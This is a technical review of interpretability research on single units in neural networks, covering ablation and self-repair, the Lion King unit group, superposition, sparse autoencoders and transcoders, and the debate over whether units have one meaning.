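Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units with a clear response are also the ones that matter. They scored each unit in several image classifiers by

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the test loss rose.

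Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits, where ablating many highly selective units had almost no effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

Redundancy could also explain why removing a selective unit may do little harm, since a network with several units that respond to cats may not need any particular one. Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout could produce such copies. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units during training, and a network with spare capacity can guard against this by copying information into just enough other units. Consistent with this, their networks trained on random labels withstood removals up to the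 dropout fraction, then lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's importance to a few classes. In a problem with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on one class alone, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing single units reduced accuracy on specific classes. Units were also more specialised for particular classes than randomly rotated directions in the same layer, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

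*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several follow-ups that seem to conflict. In one, removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes, not always the one the unit responded to, and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often stayed the same. Another confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single removals, but when it removed many units cumulatively, it found signs that selective units help. This would be expected if selective units back each other up. The review adds that ablation can show what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place.

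Language models have many near-duplicates too. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi and colleagues estimated that 85% of the units in BERT and XLNet were redundant, and that one could discard at least 92% for any particular task. But their units were coordinates of each layer's output, and the second figure depends on training a new classifier on the coordinates that remain. That figure shows that a few coordinates hold enough information for the task, but the original model might not keep working without the rest.

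### Self-repair in language models

In the OR network, $B$ behaves the same way whether or not $A$ is present. In a language model, later components can also change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a toy version. A component normally outputs $x=u$, and the result is $y=x+f(x,u)$ with

$$f(x,u)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }x=u,\\u&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

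The backup $f$ is silent in ordinary use. If an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ instead, and $y$ doesn't change.

To find such backups, McGrath and colleagues compared two measures. In a transformer, the score of each possible next token is a sum of contributions from all layers, divided by a normalisation factor. A layer's direct effect is its own term in this sum, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the score when an experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. Ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, which would tend to make the total effect larger than the direct effect.

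McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this lowered the leading token's score by less than the layer had contributed to it. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to that token, and the late layers of hidden units, which normally lower the token's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that had contributed 1 point would appear to contribute about 0.3. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair. They speculate that parts of a network occasionally fail during training, which would reward backups, but they didn't test this.

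Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied too much from token to token to correct for with a fixed percentage. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

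Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation alone. The model divides its final activations by a factor proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond, the correct token's score changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\times\text{original score}+\frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in direct effect}.$$

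Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'=1.02$. Removing the head then changes the score by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, rather than by $-0.5$. More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, even though no backup unit compensated for it.

After an ablation, hidden units contribute to self-repair mainly by cancelling less of what earlier components have written than they normally do. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to a small number of these "erasure" units, which vary with the prompt. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cancellation is common in ordinary runs. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, whereas unrelated layers would give roughly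 zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction approximately in proportion.

Cancellation and backup can produce the same ablation result but support different readings. Suppose a unit adds 1 to a score and the next layer routinely subtracts 0.4 in response. Removing the unit also removes the correction, so the score falls by 0.6. That is the unit's net contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. Now suppose the next layer normally does nothing but adds 0.4 when the unit is missing. The score again falls by 0.6, but the unit was supplying the full 1, so ablation understates its role. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the next layer did before the ablation.

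### When zero is not a neutral value

An ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Write the unit's activation as $\mu+\delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta(x)$ varies with the input, and let $v$ be its outgoing weight. Setting the activation to zero removes $v\mu+v\delta(x)$, while setting it to the average removes only $v\delta(x)$. If $\mu$ is large and $\delta$ is tiny, zeroing the unit is much like changing a bias in the next layer. This could ruin the prediction even though the unit hardly distinguishes one input from another.

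However, Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing units in networks trained on CIFAR-10 did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This is probably because the networks used ReLUs, for which zero is an ordinary value, whereas a unit that is usually either off or strongly active may rarely be near its average. In language models, zeroing can also distort the result by changing the normalisation factor. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of a small model, the correct token's score sometimes rose even though the head had been adding to it. Only the normalisation factor could have caused this.

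Zeroing a group of redundant units can make the group look essential if the experimenter does not also refit the output bias. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 30 hidden units that classifies random signals as smooth or rough. After training, 15 of the units had weights concentrated on a short stretch of the signal, and the other 15 had weights that alternated in sign along its whole length. Either group alone clearly separated the two classes. But deleting units also shifted all the outputs to one side of the decision threshold, so accuracy would have dropped to about 50% if the researchers had not refitted one number, the output bias.

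The main purpose of the study was to select informative subsets of units without using labels or the network's output. The method records whether each unit's activation is positive or negative on every input and counts how often each full pattern $\phi$ of signs occurs, which gives probabilities $p(\phi)$. It then keeps only some of the units and tries to reconstruct these probabilities by dividing the probability of each shortened pattern equally among the full patterns that fit it. If the reconstruction is $\bar p(\phi)$, the mapping entropy is

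$$S=\sum_\phi p(\phi)\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)},$$

and the best subset of a given size is the one with the lowest $S$.

For example, take a pair of twins and a third unit, with four patterns in the data:

| Twin 1 | Twin 2 | Third unit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 0.4 |
| + | + | − | 0.1 |
| − | − | + | 0.1 |
| − | − | − | 0.4 |

Keeping one twin and the third unit still identifies every pattern, so $S=0$. Keeping both twins merges the rows in pairs and gives each row a reconstructed probability of 0.25, so $S=0.8\log1.6+0.2\log0.4\approx0.19$. The method therefore rightly drops a twin. But if the four patterns were equally common, the equal division would happen to be correct and both choices would score zero, so the method could not distinguish them.

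Mele and colleagues tested the method on networks with 10 hidden units trained to imitate a network with two. When the 10 units were exact copies of the original two, the method chose one copy of each. The trained units were slightly imperfect copies, and the method had to keep four of them before it represented both originals equally. With 25 units imitating five, it had to keep 15. In the network for smooth and rough signals, subsets of 8 or 12 selected units classified better than typical random subsets of the same size, but subsets of 22 of the 30 units did not.

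The method generally chose units from only one of the two groups. Early in training it preferred the units with short-range weights. By the end, subsets of about 10 or more consisted almost entirely of the other group. Since each group can do the task alone, the selection identifies units that are sufficient for the task but doesn't show that they are necessary.

### The Lion King group

The interventions that attract the most attention involve named groups of hidden units in language models. Cammarata's October 2026 essay for Goodfire, which argues that most units have one main job, includes a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar", the villain who kills the hero Simba's father. The researchers then removed a "Lion King" group of 18 units, found by tracing which units influenced the answer. The model now answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24.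 When they instead removed 18 random units from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a real causal experiment with an appropriate control, but notes that the essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group, what values they used to remove the units, or what smaller parts of the group would do. Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model into memory, so he studied groups of 12 units in four much smaller models. A group of 12 has $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test every one. Méloux and colleagues had asked the same question about tiny networks, and Yavuz extends it to pretrained language models.

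To choose the 12 units, Yavuz first ranked units by a first-order estimate of their effect, which multiplies the planned change in activation by the slope of the margin. He then measured the effects of the top-ranked units one at a time. The 12 were the six units with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. He made all interventions at the last token of the prompt.

In the first task, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing the 12 units lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random units had no effect. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its units' separate effects. Zeroing the same 12 units also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Based on these results, the units could be described as a group for capital cities.

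But when Yavuz gave the units the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation between questions of only 0.12. Zero was therefore about 20 deviations from any value that occurred in the task. The model needed the constant signal to answer well, but there was no sign that the units carried information about any particular capital. The same unit was strongest for all ten questions. Its influence also explains why the result carried over so well to new questions, since a constant that matters for one question is likely to matter for similar ones.

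The second task used two-hop questions, which resembled the riddle. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must find Simba, the bridge, and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and used those that a model could already solve. He ran a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 units from that run into the run on the full question. He counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred the bridge to the correct answer.

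| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen units | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units in the smallest flipping subset (median) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping the answer rarely required the whole group. For the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four units in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many other chains, two subsets with no units in common could each flip the answer.

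These disjoint subsets, each of which flips the answer when patched, are nearly the reverse of the OR example, in which changing either unit alone has no effect, so they should not be taken for backups of each other. A simple threshold can produce them. Suppose four units each lower the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin starts at 1.5, patching any two flips the answer, so there are disjoint pairs. If it starts at 3.5, all four must be patched and there is only one flipping subset, although each unit has the same effect on the margin in both cases.

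The data fit this account fairly well. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz treats the link with confidence as exploratory, because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and different margins came from different questions. Most subsets also had somewhat less effect than the sum of their units' separate effects, whereas an OR pair has more, so there is little evidence that units within a subset back each other up. However, the selection would probably have missed such units. In the OR network, $A$ and $B$ each have a measured effect of zero, and the slope of the output is also zero, so neither would have been selected.

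The two-hop groups did carry something specific to their questions. They had similar effects on rephrasings of the same question but only small effects on other chains, even when Yavuz patched in activations from the matching first step. But part of the effect was just disruption, since patching in activations from an unrelated chain's full question lowered the margin about half as much as the intended patch did. We therefore can't read the group simply as the place where the model stores "Simba".

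These are pilot results from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and at most 11 chains per model. Yavuz judged the disjoint subsets by the margin between the first tokens of the two answers, without checking the text they produced. He did check the text for four subsets of four units each, on the Lion King chain in the Qwen model. All four produced "Simba", but they all shared the same two units. Low numerical precision could also have hidden small interactions. The pilot didn't test Goodfire's 18 units, which may behave differently in a model almost 20 times the size.

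### Controls for a causal reading

Intervening on random units shows how much damage any intervention of that kind would do. The random units should come from the same layers as the chosen units and have activations of similar size, because zeroing units that are already near zero changes very little. One random group per question, as in Yavuz's experiments, gives little idea of how much the effect varies between random groups. If the chosen group has a larger effect than each of 19 random groups, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. This holds only for inputs that were not used to choose the group, since a group selected for its effect on one question can be expected to have a larger effect on that question than random units do.

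Replacing units' activations with their values from another input tests whether the units carry the information in their label. The two inputs should differ in what the label describes and in as little else as possible. For example, when an experimenter patches activations from a sentence about Italy into the same sentence about France, a shift from "Paris" towards "Rome" supports the label much better than a shift towards some other wrong answer.

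To look for backups, experimenters have to remove units jointly. They can't try every combination, but they can start with units whose activations are correlated and with components whose direct effect grows after the first ablation. McGrath and colleagues used the second method to find the layers that compensated. If removing two units together does much more damage than the sum of removing each alone, each was probably a backup for the other. If it doesn't, there could still be a backup elsewhere. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement passed a broader version of this test, in which everything outside the circuit could compensate.

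Finally, the experimenter should fix the units and replacement values before testing them on new inputs. If a unit represents France, changing it should affect answers to rephrased questions about the country's capital and to questions about its currency, but should affect answers about Spain much less. Results for individual inputs are more informative than an average, which can hide a unit's role in one rare class and self-repair that varies from token to token. Reporting the original margin also helps, because an intervention that lowers it by 2 reverses an answer that leads by 1.5 but not one that leads by 3.5.

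## Labelling the units of large models and testing the labels

To intervene on a named group of hidden units, such as the Lion King group, researchers need to know what the units do. Large language models have too many units to label by hand (even GPT-2 XL has 307,200), so researchers use other language models to write and test the labels. For several years most researchers thought single units were the wrong things to label, but results from 2026 have reopened that question.

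### Why the axes of a layer might be special

A layer with 1,000 hidden units turns each input into a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and each unit gives the position along one axis. A researcher could also measure the position along any other direction. The main reason to prefer the axes is that the activation function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. Suppose we rotate the weighted sums $Wx$ by a matrix $R$ before applying $\phi$ and undo the rotation afterwards. The layer then computes

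$$VR^{\top}\phi(RWx)$$

instead of $V\phi(Wx)$, and the two usually differ. For example, two ReLUs turn the weighted sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), the ReLUs leave it alone, and rotating it back gives (1, −1).

The layer's output, $V\phi(Wx)$, has no such preferred axes. We can rotate it freely without changing the model's function, as long as we adjust the other parts of the model that share the same space. A single coordinate of the output therefore lacks the special standing of a single hidden unit. But that standing doesn't show that people can describe the unit's role.

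Early experiments on image classifiers gave conflicting results. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units, and those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. Both sets seemed to have coherent themes, so the researchers concluded that the units were no better than random directions for interpreting the layer. However, people easily find themes in small sets of images. Also, if activations are usually small but occasionally very large, the top images along a random direction may mostly be ones that strongly activate the one or two units with the largest weights in it, so the direction could seem to share those units' themes.

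David Bau and colleagues used a stricter test in 2017. They marked the parts of each image where a unit was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled "lamp" or "grass", for example. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by the two regions. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the layer, far fewer directions matched a concept, although the rotated layer contained the same information. This is good evidence that the axes are special in image classifiers. But a threshold of 4% is generous, and a unit that passes it for lamps may also respond to many other things.

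### The case against single units

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a hypothetical simple unit in a language model. It would be strongly active whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation would make the model more or less likely to produce words related to blue. Many units are less simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, describes a unit in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts similar findings by Dreyer and colleagues in the image classifier ResNet50. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Round dials may be a common theme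 for the clocks and locks, but it is hard to see how the birds fit.

Superposition offers a reason why training would produce such units. Take two concepts and a single unit, and suppose that each concept is present (with value 1) on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the other. If the unit represents only the first concept, the network misses the second whenever it occurs, and the average squared error is $p$. The unit could instead be positive for the first concept and negative for the second,

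$$h=x_1-x_2,$$

with later units reading off $[h]_+$ and $[-h]_+$. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel and the network misses both. That happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs and costs 2 each time. Sharing is therefore better when $2p^2<p$, which means $p<\tfrac12$. If each concept is present on 1% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs like this in their toy models, along with more complicated arrangements.

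If a network does this on a large scale, labelling its units is hopeless, but a method that finds the underlying directions might still work. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $h$ of a layer and computes

$$f=\big[W_e(h-b)+b_e\big]_+,\qquad \hat h=W_df+b.$$

Training reduces the error $|h-\hat h|^2$ while penalising the total size of $f$, which makes $f$ sparse. In 2023 this method appeared to work very well on a layer of 512 units, where one learned direction seemed to represent God.

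However, the learned directions made it harder to trace computations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical direction combines a very large number of units, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone following it through a layer has to account for all of them. They instead used transcoders, wide, sparse networks trained to imitate the whole layer from input to output.

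Other researchers tried to make the units themselves easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each unit's weighted sum by its softmax share among the units in the layer. In a layer of two units with sums of 4 and 1, the activations are about 3.8 and 0.05, so the larger sum nearly eliminates the other unit's activation. Foote and colleagues built graphs of the word sequences that activate each unit in models with SoLU, which few language models use. The graphs predicted activations well in early layers but less well in later ones.

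Meanwhile, confidence in the learned directions fell. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers found on closer inspection that a supposed "God" direction might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to God. Autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. Many of an autoencoder's directions also do not reappear when it is retrained. These problems weaken the argument for replacing units with learned directions, but they are not evidence that units are readable.

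### Circuits made of units

Arora and colleagues also used their verb-agreement task to compare units with autoencoder directions. The task has four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject. In the others, a phrase or clause complicates the choice of verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries".

Let $m$ be the margin for the correct verb, and write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit working alone and $\varnothing$ for the model with every candidate part held at its average. The first of their two tests then measures

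$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 for the averaged model and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. The second test, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit averaged and everything else left intact. The result should be close to zero.

Arora and colleagues chose the circuit by scoring each unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the top-scoring units on 40 new pairs. As in Yavuz's experiments, the score multiplies a difference in activation by the slope of the margin. When they calculated slopes the usual way, circuits of units were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder directions. Switching to a method called RelP closed most of the remaining gap.

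The difference between the methods matters because a local slope can be misleading. The activation function in Llama is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. At $z=-1.28$ the activation is −0.28 but the slope is zero, so an analysis based on slope would give no credit to anything that influenced $z$. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.22 and treats the function as $0.22z$, so credit can pass through. Llama's units also multiply two quantities. Slopes would give each quantity credit for the entire product, so RelP halves both shares. These approximations affect only the choice of units, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

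With this method, about 100 units were enough to control the verb. The nearly perfect circuit had about 200, which put units on par with autoencoder directions. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result. A layer's units also represent it completely, whereas an autoencoder reproduces it imperfectly and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret.

A small circuit shows only that few units matter for this choice of verb. Any of those units could still have more than one meaning, such as one that also responds to Korean text. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports exploratory experiments on Gemma-2-2B in which small groups of units could steer the model's answers, but the units often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words rather than clear meanings.

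Transcoders provide separate evidence that single units are meaningful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced the same computations in the same model, once with transcoder features and once with its most active units. Many of the features corresponded closely to single units when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Researchers designed transcoders to avoid the units, so training them would be unlikely to lead back to the units this often if unit axes were arbitrary. Some features had no matching unit, and transcoders may be most useful for those.

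### Cammarata's estimate

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, makes the most ambitious case for single units. Units in Qwen3-32B can be strongly active in both the positive and negative directions, and Cammarata calls each direction a "pole". From preliminary audits of the model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

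Cammarata had helped popularise the opposite view. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car unit famous, and he started the 2023 OpenAI project that tried to label every unit in GPT-2 XL. In that project, GPT-4 described each unit from passages that activated it, then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only 1.7% of units counted as interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in the same model have one main meaning.

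With 500 units, chance would move the 70% figure by only about 4 percentage points either way. The change in criterion is a much larger source of uncertainty. In 2023 a short machine-written description had to predict the unit's activations, whereas the new figure depends on a judgement that the unit has one main meaning. Mowshowitz therefore warns against comparing the two figures directly. Better labelling tools probably explain part of the increase, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

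Counting poles also makes the 90% figure look stronger than it would be for whole units. If 10% of poles fall outside the first group, the share of units with at least one such pole is 20% if each belongs to a different unit, and 10% if both poles of a unit always fall outside together. So between 80% and 90% of units would have one main job on each side, though the two jobs could still be unrelated. The unit $h=x_1-x_2$ in the earlier example has two clean poles, yet it is the simplest case of superposition. Ablating a unit removes both poles, although a monitor can treat them separately.

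Cammarata's argument doesn't depend only on this count. He also offers a different explanation of why units respond to several things. In what he calls recursive generalisation, a unit first learns one pattern and then others, each related to the last. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Someone who saw only the raw text would have called this unit polysemantic, but when Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words with "pr" in them.

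Superposition, by contrast, puts unrelated concepts in the same unit because they rarely occur together. In principle, one can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the things that share a unit are more alike than chance would predict. But a model trained on the whole internet offers so many possible connections that an imaginative analyst could probably find one between two things paired at random. A fair test would give analysts real units and artificial mixtures of units, without revealing which are which, and count how often they find a single theme in each kind.

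*MonoQPM* (2026) gives evidence that units can respond to several things without superposition. It studies an image classifier whose structure prevents superposition in its final features. Some of those features still respond to unrelated concepts, and the paper splits them by clustering the images that activate them. This finding fits Cammarata's claim that superposition is not the usual cause of polysemantic units, but counts against the claim that most apparent mixtures have a hidden theme.

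### Is the cat-and-car unit a V-shape unit?

The best-known example, a unit in InceptionV1, shows how hard it can be to settle on one meaning. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original account, which was that the unit "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. It is active for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail.

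These examples, such as the pool table, are useful because the old label of a unit for cats and cars didn't predict them. The V-shape label also needs to be tested on cats whose faces have no visible V. If the unit still responds to them, it detects something about cats other than the shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. It is less obvious how cat legs fit this label. Testing the unit on artificial V shapes with no other features of cats or cars, similar to the artificial curves in *Curve Detectors*, would show how much of the response the shape explains.

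Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Its definition, "one main job, often with small related offshoots", could describe almost any unit if the analyst can decide what counts as small and related. A unit with 92% of its strong activations on legal text and 8% on recipes has one main job if the analyst ignores anything below 10%, and two if the cutoff is 5%. Head Topics notes that the percentages in the audit depend on such thresholds.

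Cammarata replies that the analyst's categories may be the problem. In his view, calling a unit polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet, and the network treats the grouped meanings as similar. He suggests trying to describe a unit without using lists of nouns. This is reasonable advice for understanding how the network generalises, because it is useful to know if the network treats a fox's face and a car's front alike. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use the unit to detect foxes, since the unit will still respond to cars.

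*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which supports part of Cammarata's case. Each active unit therefore usually needs only one explanation for a particular output. But the finding is compatible with superposition, which works best when concepts rarely occur together. If a unit has two unrelated concepts that each occur independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on only 0.01% of inputs, or about one in 200 of those where at least one is present. Finding that the same unit also rarely contributes unrelated concepts on different inputs would be stronger evidence against superposition.

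Nanda still thinks superposition is real, according to *Yapay zekanın içini okumak mümkün olabilir!* in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. Other researchers also still hold the older view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in the same month as Cammarata's essay, describes polysemantic units as a pervasive problem in the best current models.

Hindustan Times said it was too early to know whether the approach would scale to the millions of units in frontier models. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but left the details to a technical companion paper that had not been published when IBTimes UK covered the essay. Larger models could well have clearer units, since Dravid and colleagues found that the units different models share become more selective with scale, although the rest remained less selective.

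### Readable parts and incomplete explanations

Nanda's worry about incomplete pictures would apply even if every unit had one clear meaning, because units can together have effects that their separate labels don't suggest.

The days of the week provide a harmless example. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how models arrange days and months in circular loops. Suppose two units represent such a loop, with the first taking the value $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and the second $\sin(2\pi k/7)$, where $k$ is 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday:

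| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second unit | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Each pole has a sensible label. The first unit's positive pole is for days close to Monday, and its negative pole is strongest for Thursday and Friday. But the first unit responds equally to Tuesday and Sunday, and only the two units together show that the days form a loop. The loop makes arithmetic easy, since moving three days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. Someone with accurate labels for both units could still miss the loop. Goodfire, which describes these loops, also published Cammarata's essay. The two ideas are compatible, because a unit can have an understandable role in a pattern that no single unit reveals.

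Cammarata answers that each unit researchers understand constrains the possible explanations of the units connected to it, as each solved word in a crossword constrains the words that cross it. He thinks this could make understanding a whole network easier than searching for one concept such as deception, which probably consists of several smaller mechanisms that researchers would have to discover first. If he is right, the last few units should be easier to explain than the first, although he describes the stronger versions of this claim as highly speculative.

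An auditor may not be able to ignore even a small remainder. A model with a million units has two million poles, so 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. If the behaviour an auditor cares about is rare, the units involved may also have the fewest examples to learn from. A high average across all units is therefore weak evidence about the units that matter most to the auditor.

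### Testing a label across the whole range

Part of the disagreement over "one meaning" disappears if we ask instead how well a label predicts the unit's activations. A unit can be active where its label does not apply, or inactive where it does. Suppose a unit labelled "blue" is active on 10,000 words in a large body of text, and 9,000 of them concern the colour. The label's precision, the share of activations that fit it, is 90%. But if the text mentions blue 50,000 times, the label's recall, the share of those mentions on which the unit is active, is only 18%. Reading a list of the unit's strongest activations can reveal the first kind of error but not the second.

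Looking only at a unit's strongest activations can also hide its weaker responses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how far a unit has one meaning by how well the passages that activate it can be told apart from those that activate other units. When the passages came from the top of the activation range, units did about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, units did noticeably worse, because their weaker activations formed several coherent groups. This is probably the clearest evidence about where the two sides of the dispute differ. Cammarata's estimate allows for offshoots and some use of low activations, and a critic who counts those as additional meanings will find many more polysemantic units.

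Weak activations can be important. If a unit reaches 10 on one passage in 10,000 and 2 on one passage in 100, its weak activations add up to 20 times as much as its strong ones. They may have little effect on any single answer but still make up most of what the unit does.

*DUNE* (2026), which splits units into more specific parts, gives three examples from a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. One unit responded to web styling and conversational prose, the second to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. In an automated test, their descriptions scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The third score shows that a description can do well even when the unit responds to quite different kinds of text. These are illustrations from a very small model, so they don't show how common such units are. The method is also designed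 to split units, so it would presumably separate a unit's responses to cats and cars whether or not the unit was responding to a V shape they share.

### Untrained networks and other data

A label can look convincing even if the unit has learned nothing. In the first hidden layer of an untrained language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a unit with random weights has a fixed weighted sum for each token, if the effect of context is ignored. These sums follow a bell curve, and the highest will typically be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the highest sum belongs to the word "lantern", the unit's strongest activations in a large text will all be on "lantern", and a list of top passages will make the unit look like a perfect lantern detector. Yet about 1,100 other tokens, with no theme in common, will also have sums more than 2 standard deviations above the mean.

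This is a reason to run the same labelling procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained units score nearly as well, the score is weak evidence about what training has produced. Researchers who fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured learned computation. They suggest that text may already combine many concepts in a way that random networks largely preserve. A good comparison for units would include weaker activations, since the lantern unit passes the test only at the top of its range.

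Labels can also depend on the text or images that researchers use to find them. Yan and colleagues examined this problem in 2025 by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training searches for a function that fits known concepts, whereas labelling searches for a concept that fits a known unit. The same statistical tools then show how far to trust the result. If we test $K$ possible labels on $n$ independent inputs, using a score that averages values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured score is within

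$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 10,000 labels, 1,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.08. A label that scores 0.85 might therefore be no better than one that scores 0.80. With 10,000 inputs the margin falls to about 0.025. Words from the same document are not independent, so a million words may provide much less evidence than the formula suggests.

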